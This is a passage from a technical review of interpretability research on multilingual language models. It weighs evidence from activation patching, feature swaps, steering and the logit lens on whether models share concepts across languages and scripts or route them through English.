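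To find out what the neurons do, Verma and colleagues replaced the activity of selected neurons on Hindi text with their average activity on English text, and vice versa. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. Replacing neurons that respond only to native script multiplied Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Hindi by 7.7, and made many of the 1B model's continuations switch from Hindi to English. Replacing neurons selected in both scripts changed the 1B model's perplexity by only about 5% in either language, but more than doubled Gemma-2-2B's perplexity on Hindi. In the main text, Verma and colleagues say that these script-invariant neurons support stable generation, but in the appendix they describe them as not causally important. The small effect in the 1B model fits both readings, because the neurons may do little, or they may do the same thing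 in Hindi and English, so that one language's average works as well as the other's.

Both sets of findings can be true of one model. In Karne's data, roughly 3 of the 22 features active on a Serbian sentence disappear when the script changes, and these could include units of the kind that Verma and colleagues study. A direct test would apply each method to the other study's texts, counting all active features on native and romanised Hindi and selecting language-associated units separately for the two Serbian scripts. The results of Verma and colleagues establish that models have units dedicated to script, but not that models organise content by script.

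### How models produce a script

If script and content are at least partly separate inside a model, it should be possible to change one and keep the other. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, did this with Hindi and Arabic, using the Latin spellings that people actually use for them. At each layer ℓ of four Llama and Aya models, they averaged the residual stream over 900 sentences in native script and over the same sentences in Latin script, and took the direction from one average to the other:

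v(ℓ) = (h_Latin(ℓ) − h_native(ℓ)) / ‖h_Latin(ℓ) − h_native(ℓ)‖

The denominator is the length of the difference, so v(ℓ) has length 1. Adding a small multiple of v(ℓ) at every layer made Llama-3.1-8B respond in Latin letters to questions asked in Devanagari, the native script of Hindi. Subtracting it changed Latin output to native script even more reliably. In one example, the model gave a sensible answer to a Hindi question about managing time, in Hindi written in Latin letters.

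The direction also worked on languages that were not used to construct it, moving text in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin script. Reversing it gave less consistent results, sometimes pushing Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The direction seems to encode whether a script is Latin, but not which other script to use.

Gurgurov and colleagues traced the choice of script to a few attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each move information separately. They copied the activity of five heads in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanised Hindi. Doing this for every generated token changed the output to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, while using five random heads never did. Heads found with Hindi and Arabic also controlled the script of most of the other languages the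 researchers tried, including Russian and Greek. No similarly small group of heads produces Latin script. When the researchers silenced the ten most influential heads, 20% of native-script outputs switched to Latin and no Latin output switched the other way, so they regard Latin as the default.

These experiments support the idea that a model can determine much of what it will write before it determines the script. They also match the late drop in overlap between the Serbian scripts, since the internal states for native and romanised text became easier to tell apart in later layers. However, they concern the script a model writes in, and a model could set its output script in late layers while still using different features to read the two scripts.

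The Latin default raises the awkward possibility that the representation common to two scripts is itself a spelling. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to read the layers before the output, and found signs of Latin spellings inside models that write in other scripts, which they call latent romanisation. While Llama-2 7B translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi, layers 20 to 29 at times favoured pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari spelling replaced them. Gurgurov and colleagues found latent romanisation at higher rates when models converted words directly from one script to another, for example from Malayalam script into Greek or Cyrillic letters.

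If a model also romanised what it reads, it could turn вода into something like "voda" and process both Serbian versions as Latin text. The overlap of 0.73 would then reflect a common spelling and wouldn't be evidence of a common meaning. But the evidence for latent romanisation doesn't show that models romanise their input. Both groups looked for it only in the last ten layers and while the model was producing a word, and Gurgurov and colleagues caution that readings of this kind are not direct causal evidence. The two Serbian versions overlap heavily long before the output. More importantly, a common spelling can't explain the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases, because romanising вода gives "voda", not "water".

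Saji and colleagues also tested how a model encodes the words it reads. They had the model translate a word such as "elephant" in one prompt and "sun" in another, then copied the residual stream at the end of "elephant" into the same position in the "sun" prompt. If the model then writes the Hindi word for elephant, the copied activations must represent the concept of an elephant in a form that the rest of the network can express in Hindi. They compared source words in native script with the same words romanised, and report that the model encodes the concept similarly in both. Counting features can't provide this kind of evidence, although the experiment covers only single words in a translation task, not whole sentences.

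### Common meaning or common topic

Shared tokens thus poorly explain the overlap of 0.39 between English sentences and Russian paraphrases. A shared topic explains it much better, because the unrelated sentences Karne used as a baseline are about other subjects.

The labels Karne lists for individual features give some idea of what the features track. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in both English and Russian. Other labels include "political leaders", "musical instruments", "tourism" and "diseases and conditions". Karne picked these examples to illustrate failures of the labels in one Serbian script, so they aren't a random sample. But most of the labels name a subject, and a feature for musical instruments would fire in the same way on instructions for playing a violin and for repairing one.

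A first test of whether topic explains the effect could use the existing sentences. FLORES+ labels its sentences by topic, and 91 of Karne's 300 are about travel and tourism. The test would compare an English travel sentence with a Russian travel sentence that has a different meaning. If their overlap were close to 0.39, topic would explain nearly all of the effect, and if it were close to 0.13, topic at this level would explain almost none. But the labels are broad. Two sentences about the same castle have more in common than a sentence about a castle and one about travel insurance, so a translation might still score high because it shares a narrower topic with the original.

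Better tests would use pairs in which spelling, topic and meaning do not all match. False friends are words that look the same in two languages but mean different things. For example, столица means "chair" in Serbian and "capital city" in Russian. A feature that detects the string should fire on both. A feature for chairs should fire on Serbian столица, Russian стул and English "chair", but not on Russian столица. Words with several senses allow a similar test within one language. English "spring" can mean a season, a source of water or a metal coil, for which French uses "printemps", "source" and "ressort". Features that follow meaning should therefore divide English sentences containing "spring" according to which French word would translate it.

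Both kinds of pair separate meaning from spelling but not from topic, since a sentence about chairs and one about capital cities also differ in topic. Separating meaning from topic requires changing the claim while keeping the topic and the words the same. For example, "The dog chased the postman" translates into French as "Le chien a poursuivi le facteur", and reversing the roles gives "Le facteur a poursuivi le chien" (the postman chased the dog). If shared features reflect only which things a sentence mentions, the English sentence's features should overlap equally with those of both French sentences. If they also reflect who did what to whom, the overlap should be greater with the correct translation.

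Neither of Karne's studies included such a comparison, but his instructions to the native speakers nearly describe one. He told them to reject any paraphrase that swapped subject and object, reversed a comparison or flipped a negation. His example was a sentence in which a committee votes to approve a budget, with a faulty paraphrase in which the committee votes to reject it. Sentences like the faulty one, written deliberately and translated into Russian, would be a far more demanding baseline than unrelated sentences.

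The difference would probably be small even in a model that understands both sentences perfectly, because both contain a dog, a postman and a chase. Karne's method also reads the features at the last token, and a model might instead represent the roles at the tokens for "dog" and "postman", or in a combination of features that no single dictionary entry captures. Equal overlap would therefore show that these features don't distinguish the roles at that position, but the model could still represent them elsewhere. Nor would equal overlap weaken the case that models represent individual concepts, because a feature can represent dogs in every language without encoding whether the dog is chasing or running away.

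## Replacing and removing shared features to see whether the model uses them

Researchers test whether a model uses its shared features by changing its internal state as it runs and observing the output. If a model represents German "Buch" (book) by a concept that isn't tied to German, copying the internal state that "Buch" produces into the model's run on a French-to-Chinese translation prompt should make it output the Chinese word for book.

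### Copying a word into another prompt

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model trained mostly on English text. Each prompt contains five single-word translations and then an unfinished one. A prompt for translating "cloud" into French ends with *English: "cloud" - Français: "*, and the model should continue with "nuage". To score an answer, they add up the probabilities the model gives to the first tokens of all acceptable translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. For "shop" in French, "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count.

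They began by patching the last token of the prompt. A source prompt asks the model to translate "Buch" from German into Italian, and a target prompt asks it to translate "citron" (lemon) from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues took the residual stream at the end of the source prompt after a given layer, put it in the same place in the target prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did this for each of the model's 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts. The result depended on the layer:

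| Layer patched | Word the model favours | What the patch has replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither output language nor concept |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | Output language |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | Output language and concept |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the model can only produce it by combining the output language of one prompt with the concept of the other. At layers 12 to 16, the last token apparently already encodes that the answer should be in Italian, but later layers still have to get the concept from the word "citron" earlier in the target prompt. From about layer 16, the patched state also contains the concept.

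To check the early layers, Dumas and colleagues also patched in states from prompts that paired random words in random languages, so the model could not infer an output language. Patching at layers up to 11 did not harm the translation, which suggests that the last token holds no information about the particular translation in those layers. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B show a smaller "limone" effect, so language and concept may appear at closer layers in those models.

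Even in Llama 2, the order of the two steps doesn't show that the concept is independent of language. Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses. If concept and language are independent, the model turns "citron" into a general representation of lemons and then expresses it in whatever language the prompt requires. If they are entangled, the model represents "citron" as a specifically French word and maps it to its Italian or Chinese counterpart. With 20 languages, entanglement would require 380 mappings, one for each ordered pair of languages, whereas independence would require only 20 ways of expressing a concept.

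### Averaging a concept over several languages

To choose between the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt. They copied the residual stream at the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron", from some layer j onward. The model then favoured 书, the Chinese word for book, when j was 15 or lower. When patching started later, the end of the prompt already contained the information about lemons.

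Both hypotheses allow this result, since an entangled model could have a mapping from German to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore replaced the single state with an average over k source prompts, which all contain the same concept but in different languages:

h̄(α) = (1/k) · [h₁(α) + h₂(α) + … + hₖ(α)], for every layer α from j onwards

Here hᵢ(α) is the residual stream at layer α on the last token of the word in source prompt i. The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the prompts asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.

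Suppose the state for concept C in language ℓ is a sum z(C) + z(ℓ), as it could be if the two are independent. The average is then

z(C) + (1/k) · [z(ℓ₁) + z(ℓ₂) + … + z(ℓₖ)]

and the concept part is intact. Under entanglement, the average would be a blend of five language-specific words that suits none of the model's mappings, so the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall. In fact it rose above the level reached with the German word alone.

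As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that contained the same word but different example translations. This did not raise the probability, so the gain doesn't come merely from averaging out the effects of the examples. Averaging over languages also helped in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

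### Does surviving the average imply a common concept?

The averaging test is good evidence against complete entanglement, in which the states for "Buch" and Spanish "libro" have nothing in common. But some of the many arrangements between complete entanglement and complete independence would produce the same result.

Suppose the state for "book" in language i is c + uᵢ, where c is common to all languages and uᵢ is specific to language i. Suppose also that c and the uᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The average over five languages is c plus a remainder of length √5/5, or about 0.45. Averaging preserves c and more than halves the length of the language-specific part, so a model that uses c should translate better from the average than from any single language. Yet half of the squared length of each original state was language-specific. The improvement that Dumas and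 colleagues found is therefore compatible with considerable entanglement between concept and language. They write that finer-grained work is needed to find out how far models specialise a concept to a language.

The states might also be language-specific but close together. Their average would then lie among them, and a mapping that tolerates small errors would still read it correctly. If the states for "book" in all languages lie closer to one another than to those for "newspaper", the model arguably does have an approximate shared representation. The test would then have to show how precise that representation is, which is difficult with the words that Dumas and colleagues used. The words come from a list of 200 basic, picturable English words, and a rough location is most likely to be enough to identify words such as "book" and "lemon".

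The main test has another weakness. Its target prompt asks for a Chinese word, and one of the five source words is Chinese, so a fifth of the average comes from a state the model formed while reading the word it is supposed to write. The German-to-Italian control doesn't have this advantage, so comparing the two doesn't show that the gain comes from averaging over languages in general.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging under stricter conditions at several points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. They took 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "poverty", from a collection of human translations. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the source prompts, which still left 42 language pairs to average over for French to English. They also required the whole word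 to match, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

For most target pairs, the model translated the averaged state at least as accurately as it translated the actual word without patching. Chinese among the source words can't explain this for English output, because no source prompt contained English. (Chinese output is a less clean test, since the sources included Cantonese, which has many written words in common with Mandarin.)

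However, after inspecting individual answers, Körner and colleagues conclude that some of the gain reflects a change in the model's behaviour and not an improvement in its ability to translate. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model could translate it as "avocado", and with patching it wrote "attorney", the answer the dataset expects. The averaged state comes from words such as Spanish "abogado", which only means a lawyer, so the ambiguity is gone before the model begins to translate. Similarly, the model copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but wrote "tower" when it received the average. The averaged states do seem to contain a particular sense of a word, as a concept should, but the higher score doesn't mean that averaging has purified the concept.

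The errors indicate how precise the averaged states are. Native speakers classified the answers and judged more of the errors partly right than completely wrong. Many named another concept of the same kind, such as "dress" instead of "skirt". Rare words were translated less accurately than common ones, and for French and Spanish input, patching reduced accuracy on the rarest words. Representations seem to match closely across languages for common nouns but only roughly for rare ones.

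### Other tasks and other kinds of concept

A translation prompt may itself cause the shared representations that the experiment is meant to detect. Its five example translations set up a task in which the model has to express the meaning of the next word in another language. The model might form language-independent states for this task but not when it continues an ordinary German story.

A second test by Dumas and colleagues partly addresses this. They gave the model a list of words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and patched an averaged state into the last word, so that the model had to define a concept it had not read. The averaged states came from translation prompts in one condition and from single-language definition prompts in the other. They then used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning the resulting definitions were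 to dictionary definitions.

The patched model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when it read the word normally. States averaged over several languages worked slightly better than states from one language. States from translations and definitions worked about equally well, so the shared representation doesn't depend on a request to translate. When the model wrote in English, none of the source prompts contained English. But lists of definitions direct a model's attention to the meaning of isolated words, so a harder test would take the state for "Buch" from the middle of a German news report. Similarity scores are also imprecise, because a definition of a lime could score well as a definition of a lemon.

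Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts may behave differently, and that they did not study concepts specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. The averaging test can't be applied to such a word, because it has no equivalents in other languages to average. Researchers could still patch the German state into an English prompt that asks for a definition. If the model produced a good definition, it would show that the model can use a concept in English that only German has a word for. That would be more persuasive than success with "book", because the model could not have learned the link between the two languages from a pair of matching words.

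### Swapping features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Dumas and colleagues replaced whole residual-stream vectors, so their results don't show that a sparse autoencoder's features carry the concept. The effect could depend on parts of the vector that the autoencoder fails to capture. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on features directly in the "opposite of small" study.

The researchers divide the task into three parts, which are an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (small) and an output language. The attribution graphs contain a group of features for each part, and the researchers tried to change one part at a time.

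To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites at the last token of each prompt and switched on a group of features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. Features later in the circuit that promote the answer "large" became weaker, while earlier features stayed the same, as expected from the attribution graphs.

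To change which word the model gave the opposite of, researchers replaced the features for size at the word "small", "petit" or 小 with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot". The model responded with an opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. To change the output language, they replaced features in the first few layers that detect the language of the text, such as those for an opening quotation mark in French. The model then gave an answer with the same meaning in a different language.

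These swaps provide much better evidence than a count of the features that fire in all three languages. Swapping features that merely accompanied the computation would not change the answer in such a specific way. Because the replacement features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, the French and Chinese computations must be able to use features found in English. The evidence supports the claim that these groups of features are language-agnostic and not just shared.

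To swap the operation, however, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the intervention only began to work at about four times. If these features alone caused the model to look for a synonym, their normal strength should have been enough. Other features may carry some of the same instruction, or the cross-layer transcoder may capture only part of it. Such a strong intervention may also make the model respond to a direction that has little influence in normal use. The intervention probably did not just disrupt the model, since a disrupted model would be unlikely to produce a fitting synonym in the correct language. The threshold was also fairly consistent across the three languages, which would be a coincidence if each had its own circuit for synonyms.

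The method also misses an important step. The features for opposites seem to promote "large" mainly by changing which earlier tokens the model's attention heads attend to, and the attribution graph does not include this kind of influence. Lindsey and colleagues call this something like a counterexample to their approach. The swaps show that the step from "opposite" and "small" to "large" responds to the same features in each language, but the attention heads might carry it out differently in French than in Chinese.

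The swaps cover only one simple kind of problem in three languages. They also don't test whether the features for smallness respond to other wordings, or whether those features are independent of English, which the researchers think is the model's default output language.

### Removing and steering grammatical features

Brinkmann and colleagues tested far more languages, but looked at grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. The sentences came from a collection in which linguists have marked every word's grammatical properties.

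For each property and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations in the model's middle layer and predicts whether a sentence contains, for example, a plural. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influences the probe. Patching thousands of features one by one would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which approximates the effect of changing a feature's activation from a to a′ as

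effect ≈ (slope of the probe's score with respect to the feature) · (a′ − a)

In practice, they took the slope at several points between a and a′, which is more accurate. They kept the 32 most influential features for each property and language, and found overlaps of up to 50% between languages. At a Jaccard overlap of 0.5, two sets of 32 share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

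This measure is stricter than counting every feature that fires, because it includes only features that influence the probe. However, the SAEs' training data may have raised the overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the SAEs mainly on English text, so they may have learned few features specific to Turkish or Chinese. They would then have to represent Turkish activations largely with features learned from English.

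Next, they ablated all features that were influential in at least two languages, and the performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it nearly as much, to 64%. The probes thus depend mainly on a small group of features that many languages share.

But the probes are separate from the model, and researchers trained them to extract any information they could. The model might produce plurals in another way. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also steered the model while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each property, they set one chosen feature to a multiple of the highest activation they had observed, then compared the translation with an unsteered one. If the past-tense feature plays the same role in each language, strengthening it should turn present-tense verbs into past-tense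 ones in every output language.

In tests on 64 examples per setting, steering a single feature was often enough to change the intended property, though for some properties it often failed. Steering rarely affected the other properties. If it had only damaged the translations, tense, number and gender should often have changed together. However, success was measured by applying the same probes to the finished translations. Probes can misclassify strange sentences, and steering sometimes produced nonsense such as endless repetition.

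On more natural sentences, Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength of the intervention separately for different properties and languages. One feature could still play the same role in every language while having more influence in some than in others, but the result would be stronger if a single setting had worked for all properties and languages.

Grammatical categories are also a special case. The plural has a fairly stable meaning across languages, but the grammatical gender of nouns often does not: the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French. A feature for masculine gender that works in both languages would represent a category of grammar and not a property of the moon. (The steering experiments avoid much of this problem by testing pronouns for people.)

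### Information that the model does not use

The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku make it likely that the targeted features influence the output when they fire, and steering does the same for some grammatical features. Researchers have only counted the thousands of other features, so those could still fire without influencing the output.

Brinkmann and colleagues came across such cases, in which features had a large effect on a probe but not on the text the model generated. They report this only anecdotally, and suggest that models may represent a property separately for understanding text and for producing it. If so, the model might still use such a feature to understand text, and an experiment on the output could miss this.

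Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a clearer case in Gemma 3 4B. They compared the model's internal states at the last token of the prompt when it was about to translate into Swedish and when it was about to translate into Nynorsk, a closely related written form of Norwegian. They did the same for Russian and Ukrainian. In layers 24 and 25, 50 SAE features accounted for 91 to 95% of the difference between the average states for the two languages in a pair. Yet strengthening or removing these features hardly ever changed the output language, and replacing the entire state changed it in only 6 to 7% of cases.

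The opposite happened when the target language was English. Replacing the entire state made the model write in English in 76 to 97% of cases, but changing the relevant SAE features had no effect, even at four times the normal strength. At the layers where the switch to English happened, 50 features accounted for only about half of the difference between the states. An SAE can therefore find features that have no effect where researchers test them, and can also miss a direction that has a large effect.

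Qian and Scherrer changed only one position at one layer at a time, so the model may use the distinction between Swedish and Nynorsk elsewhere. A different dictionary might contain features for the switch to English. All of these features concern the output language, not the content.

A successful patch can mislead researchers about what it transferred. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that the model translates well from one language but badly from another (for example, into English from Hindi and Kashmiri, respectively). They patched the state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. If the translation improved, the patch might have supplied the sentence's content, or only a general instruction to write good English. To tell which, they also tried patching in the state from a different sentence and the average state over many sentences, neither of which can supply the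 right content.

Up to layer 16, the sentence that the patched state came from made almost no difference. At layer 17, states from the same sentence began to help and states from a different sentence did harm, and the two differed by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation. The contrast was much greater in a reading test with four possible answers. Patching at layer 17 with states from the same question, in a language in which the model had answered it correctly, raised accuracy to 71%, while states from other questions left it near chance (25%).

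The patched state may contain little more than the letter the model was about to write, since the answers are the letters A to D in every language. That could explain the result without any transfer of understanding from one language to another. In the translations from Hindi and Kashmiri, both prompts ask for English, so the patch could supply the first English words of the answer. Dumas and colleagues avoid this problem when they patch the source word, because the model has to produce the concept in a language that most of their source prompts do not contain.

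The two studies also seem to disagree about whether the output language or the concept comes first. In Llama 2 7B, the language comes first. Qian and Scherrer find that Gemma first acquires a general tendency towards English, then the content one layer later, and settles on most other languages only around layer 24. They found the same order in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual questions in which the concept came before the language, so the order may depend on the task as well as the model. Either order would allow a common representation of content.

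Qian and Scherrer also divided the features in each patched state into generic ones, active for at least 90% of the sentences in a given comparison, and ones that varied from sentence to sentence. Removing the varying features before patching improved the result at layer 16. From layer 17 on, it made the translations worse, by 3.6 points at first and by 18.5 points at layer 28. The varying features therefore begin to matter at the layer where the content arrives, while the generic ones are enough to make the model write in English. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at every layer, probably because it also removed generic ones.

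The same method could test more directly whether shared features represent a sentence's content. Researchers could select the features that fire on both a sentence and its translation but not on other sentences about the same topic, and ablate them while the model answers questions about the sentence in each language. If the model uses these features as a common representation, ablating them should worsen its answers in both languages more than ablating other features that are equally active and vary just as much between sentences.

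## Reading intermediate layers to see whether the common code is English

Copying the state for German "Buch" into a French-to-Chinese prompt would also work if the model translated every foreign word into English. "Buch", "libro" and 书 would then all produce roughly the state for "book", and averaging over languages, as Dumas and colleagues did, would preserve it. Researchers have mostly tested whether the common code consists of English words by examining which words the middle layers make most likely.

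### What the logit lens measures

To choose the next token, a transformer compares the last state of the residual stream with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison after an earlier layer ℓ:

score(t) = u(t) · norm(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output step, and u(t) is the output vector of token t. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

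*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gives four French words with Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) without one. The last layer correctly ranks 花 first, but several middle layers rank "flower" first, even though the prompt contains no English.

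The researchers had the models translate words, repeat words and fill the gap in a sentence such as a definition. For Chinese, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly. In translation and gap-filling, neither version had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English version then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese version spiked only in the last five layers. Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all showed this pattern. However, when the models only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese version rose alongside that of the English one.

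An English reading doesn't make the state an English word, because the lens only registers the part of the state that lies along the output vectors. To estimate how large that part is, Wendler and colleagues computed what they call token energy:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u(t)) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u(s), u(t)) over all pairs of tokens)

On this scale, the output vectors average 1. In the 70B model, E was around 0.2 while English dominated and rose to 0.3 in the last ten layers, where Chinese took over. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts biased towards English, not with English words. But token energy is weak evidence for this, because E is only 0.3 even at the end, when the state has to determine a particular Chinese word. A low value therefore shows that the state contains much besides an output word, and an English word could still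 be part of it.

### English in ordinary text, code and images

Models might pass through English when they fill in a single word in a fixed template, but not when they write ordinary text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested this by having four newer models write 720 sentences each and checking, for every word, whether the logit lens decoded its English equivalent. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens decoded English words before the model wrote "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not before it wrote "du" or "le".

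In Mandarin, 71% of Gemma-2-27B's words passed this check, compared with 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B, which covers the most languages. Nouns and verbs passed more often than grammatical words. Some passes mean little because the lens can't distinguish words spelled the same in both languages, such as Dutch and English "water". Schut and colleagues conclude that models make their main decisions about content in a space close to English.

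In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model maps all kinds of input, including code and images, into one space where similar meanings lie close together. If one language dominates the training text, its words can be used to interpret this space. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts and compared the probabilities of the next Chinese token and its English translation across layers. The English token was more probable from layer 17 to layer 31.

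English words also appeared in the middle layers when the input was code or images. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 leaned towards "and", which would continue a list in English but not in Python. When the model LLaVA processed pictures of a single colour, the nearest token in some middle layers was the name of that colour more than 20% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also compared whole states without using the lens. The states for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value, which word-for-word translation can't explain. They also paired 2,233 English sentences with a formal notation that records who did what to whom. A sentence was closer to its own notation than to the same notation with the two people's names swapped. Swapping the names changes the claim but keeps the words and topic fixed, a control that Karne's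 studies lacked. The test doesn't compare two human languages, though, and one of the models, BLOOM, did little better than chance.

### Three readings of the same pattern

The English words in the middle layers have at least three possible explanations. The model might translate content into English and work with the English words. It might hold content in a common space that is closer to English than to other languages. Or the space might be neutral, with English as the default output, so that a concept leads to its English word unless something steers it toward another language.

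The logit lens can't distinguish between them. Suppose that c is a direction for the concept of a flower, e a direction for English and z one for Chinese, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. These invented states and output vectors, with the rescaling step left out, illustrate the problem:

| Reading | Middle state | Output vector of "flower" | Output vector of 花 | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
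| Translation into English | 3.75c + 5e | 0.6c + 0.8e | 0.6c + 0.8z | 6.25 and 2.25 |
| Common space nearest to English | 10c + 5e | 0.6c + 0.8e | 0.6c + 0.8z | 10 and 6 |
| Neutral space, English as default | 10c | 0.8c + 0.6e | 0.4c + 0.92z | 8 and 4 |

In the top row, the state is the output vector of "flower" made 6.25 times longer. In the bottom row, the state contains no English, and "flower" scores higher than 花 because its output vector has a larger share of the concept. "Flower" leads by four points in both rows, which makes it about 55 times as probable as 花.

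Interventions can separate the readings better, because each one predicts something different:

| Reading | Steering with a vector from another language | Removing the English part of middle states | Meanings that share an English word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into English | Works only as far as the vector resembles the English one | Damages content in every language | Tend to merge |
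| Common space nearest to English | Works from any language, perhaps best from English | Leaves content intact | Stay apart |
| Neutral space, English as default | Works equally well from any language | Has little effect, because the states have no such part | Stay apart |

### Steering, mixing and removing English

Schut and colleagues steered their models towards topics such as animals while the models wrote in a given language. They built the steering vectors from sentences in different languages and counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. In their view, this rules out a universal space, in which vectors from every language should work equally well.

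Wu and colleagues got a different result with sentiment. They had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts, and steered it with the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad", or between their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. The English pair worked about as well as the pair in the language of the text. The results may differ partly because many words can make a review sound positive, whereas the topic experiment required one particular word. English vectors may also be more accurate because the models have seen more English, which would give them an advantage even in a neutral space.

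Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that models literally translate into English. They mixed, in varying proportions, the Dutch and English states for facts such as the capital of Canada, much as Dumas and colleagues averaged states over languages. The mixing mainly changed the language of the answer, without a significant loss of accuracy. The models also tended to answer in English. A common space with English as its default output would produce both results, so the results don't favour the English-centred view over its rivals.

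The results of Qian and Scherrer also suggest that English and content are partly separate, since the tendency towards English appears one layer before the content in Gemma 3 4B. If the English came only from translating the sentence's words, it should not appear before the content. Adding one averaged direction, the same for every sentence, switched the output to English as effectively as replacing the entire state. However, the direction came from prompts that asked for English, so it may encode that request rather than a default towards English.

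Attempts to remove English have been less informative. *LangFIR* (2026), which presents a method for finding language-specific features, reports that ablating the top two features for a language in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affects others. Ablating the two English features, however, changed almost nothing, even for English. *LangFIR* suggests that information about English may be spread over many features along with general concepts. If so, removing two features can't show what would happen without English.

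English allows "any" in "I didn't see any dogs" but not in "I saw any dogs", and Mandarin has a related rule for question words that can also mean "anything". *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026) reports that ablating a direction for the English rule weakened that rule in all 11 models. If Mandarin relied on the English rule, the ablation should have weakened the Mandarin rule to a similar degree. Only one model fitted that prediction, while two fitted separate rules, one was in between and seven matched none of the categories fixed in advance. The English rule is therefore not a general pivot for Mandarin grammar, though this is weak evidence about nouns such as "flower".

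If a model translates into English, confusions between meanings should be the clearest sign. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark of false friends, such as German "Angel", which means "fishing rod". Models often choose the meaning from the language with more training text. But "Angel" is spelled the same in both languages, so a model could make this mistake as it reads the word, without translating anything. A better test would use words like French "léger" and "clair", which can both be translated as "light" but look nothing like it.

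### English as the default output of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses multilingual features but favors English when it produces an answer. When the model is asked for the opposite of "small", the multilingual features that promote largeness often have stronger direct links to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in one language.

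The features for an English opening quotation mark help to produce "large" mainly by inhibiting other features that suppress the English word. Their direct effect on the features that promote the word is weak and mixed. One of the inhibited features promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses them in other languages, above all English. Lindsey and colleagues call this indirect effect double inhibition, and they describe English as the model's default output.

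This wiring could make a logit lens show English even if the model isn't translating anything. A feature's direct effect on an output word depends on how closely the feature's direction matches the word's output vector, and the lens measures the same match. If a multilingual feature for largeness matches "large" better than the French "grand", it will raise the lens's score for "large" in the middle layers, whatever the language of the prompt.

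The evidence that English is the default comes from links in the attribution graphs of a few short prompts. In their experiments on output language, the researchers replaced one language's features with another's, so they didn't test what happens without any language features. If English is the default, suppressing the French features without adding others should make the model answer "large".

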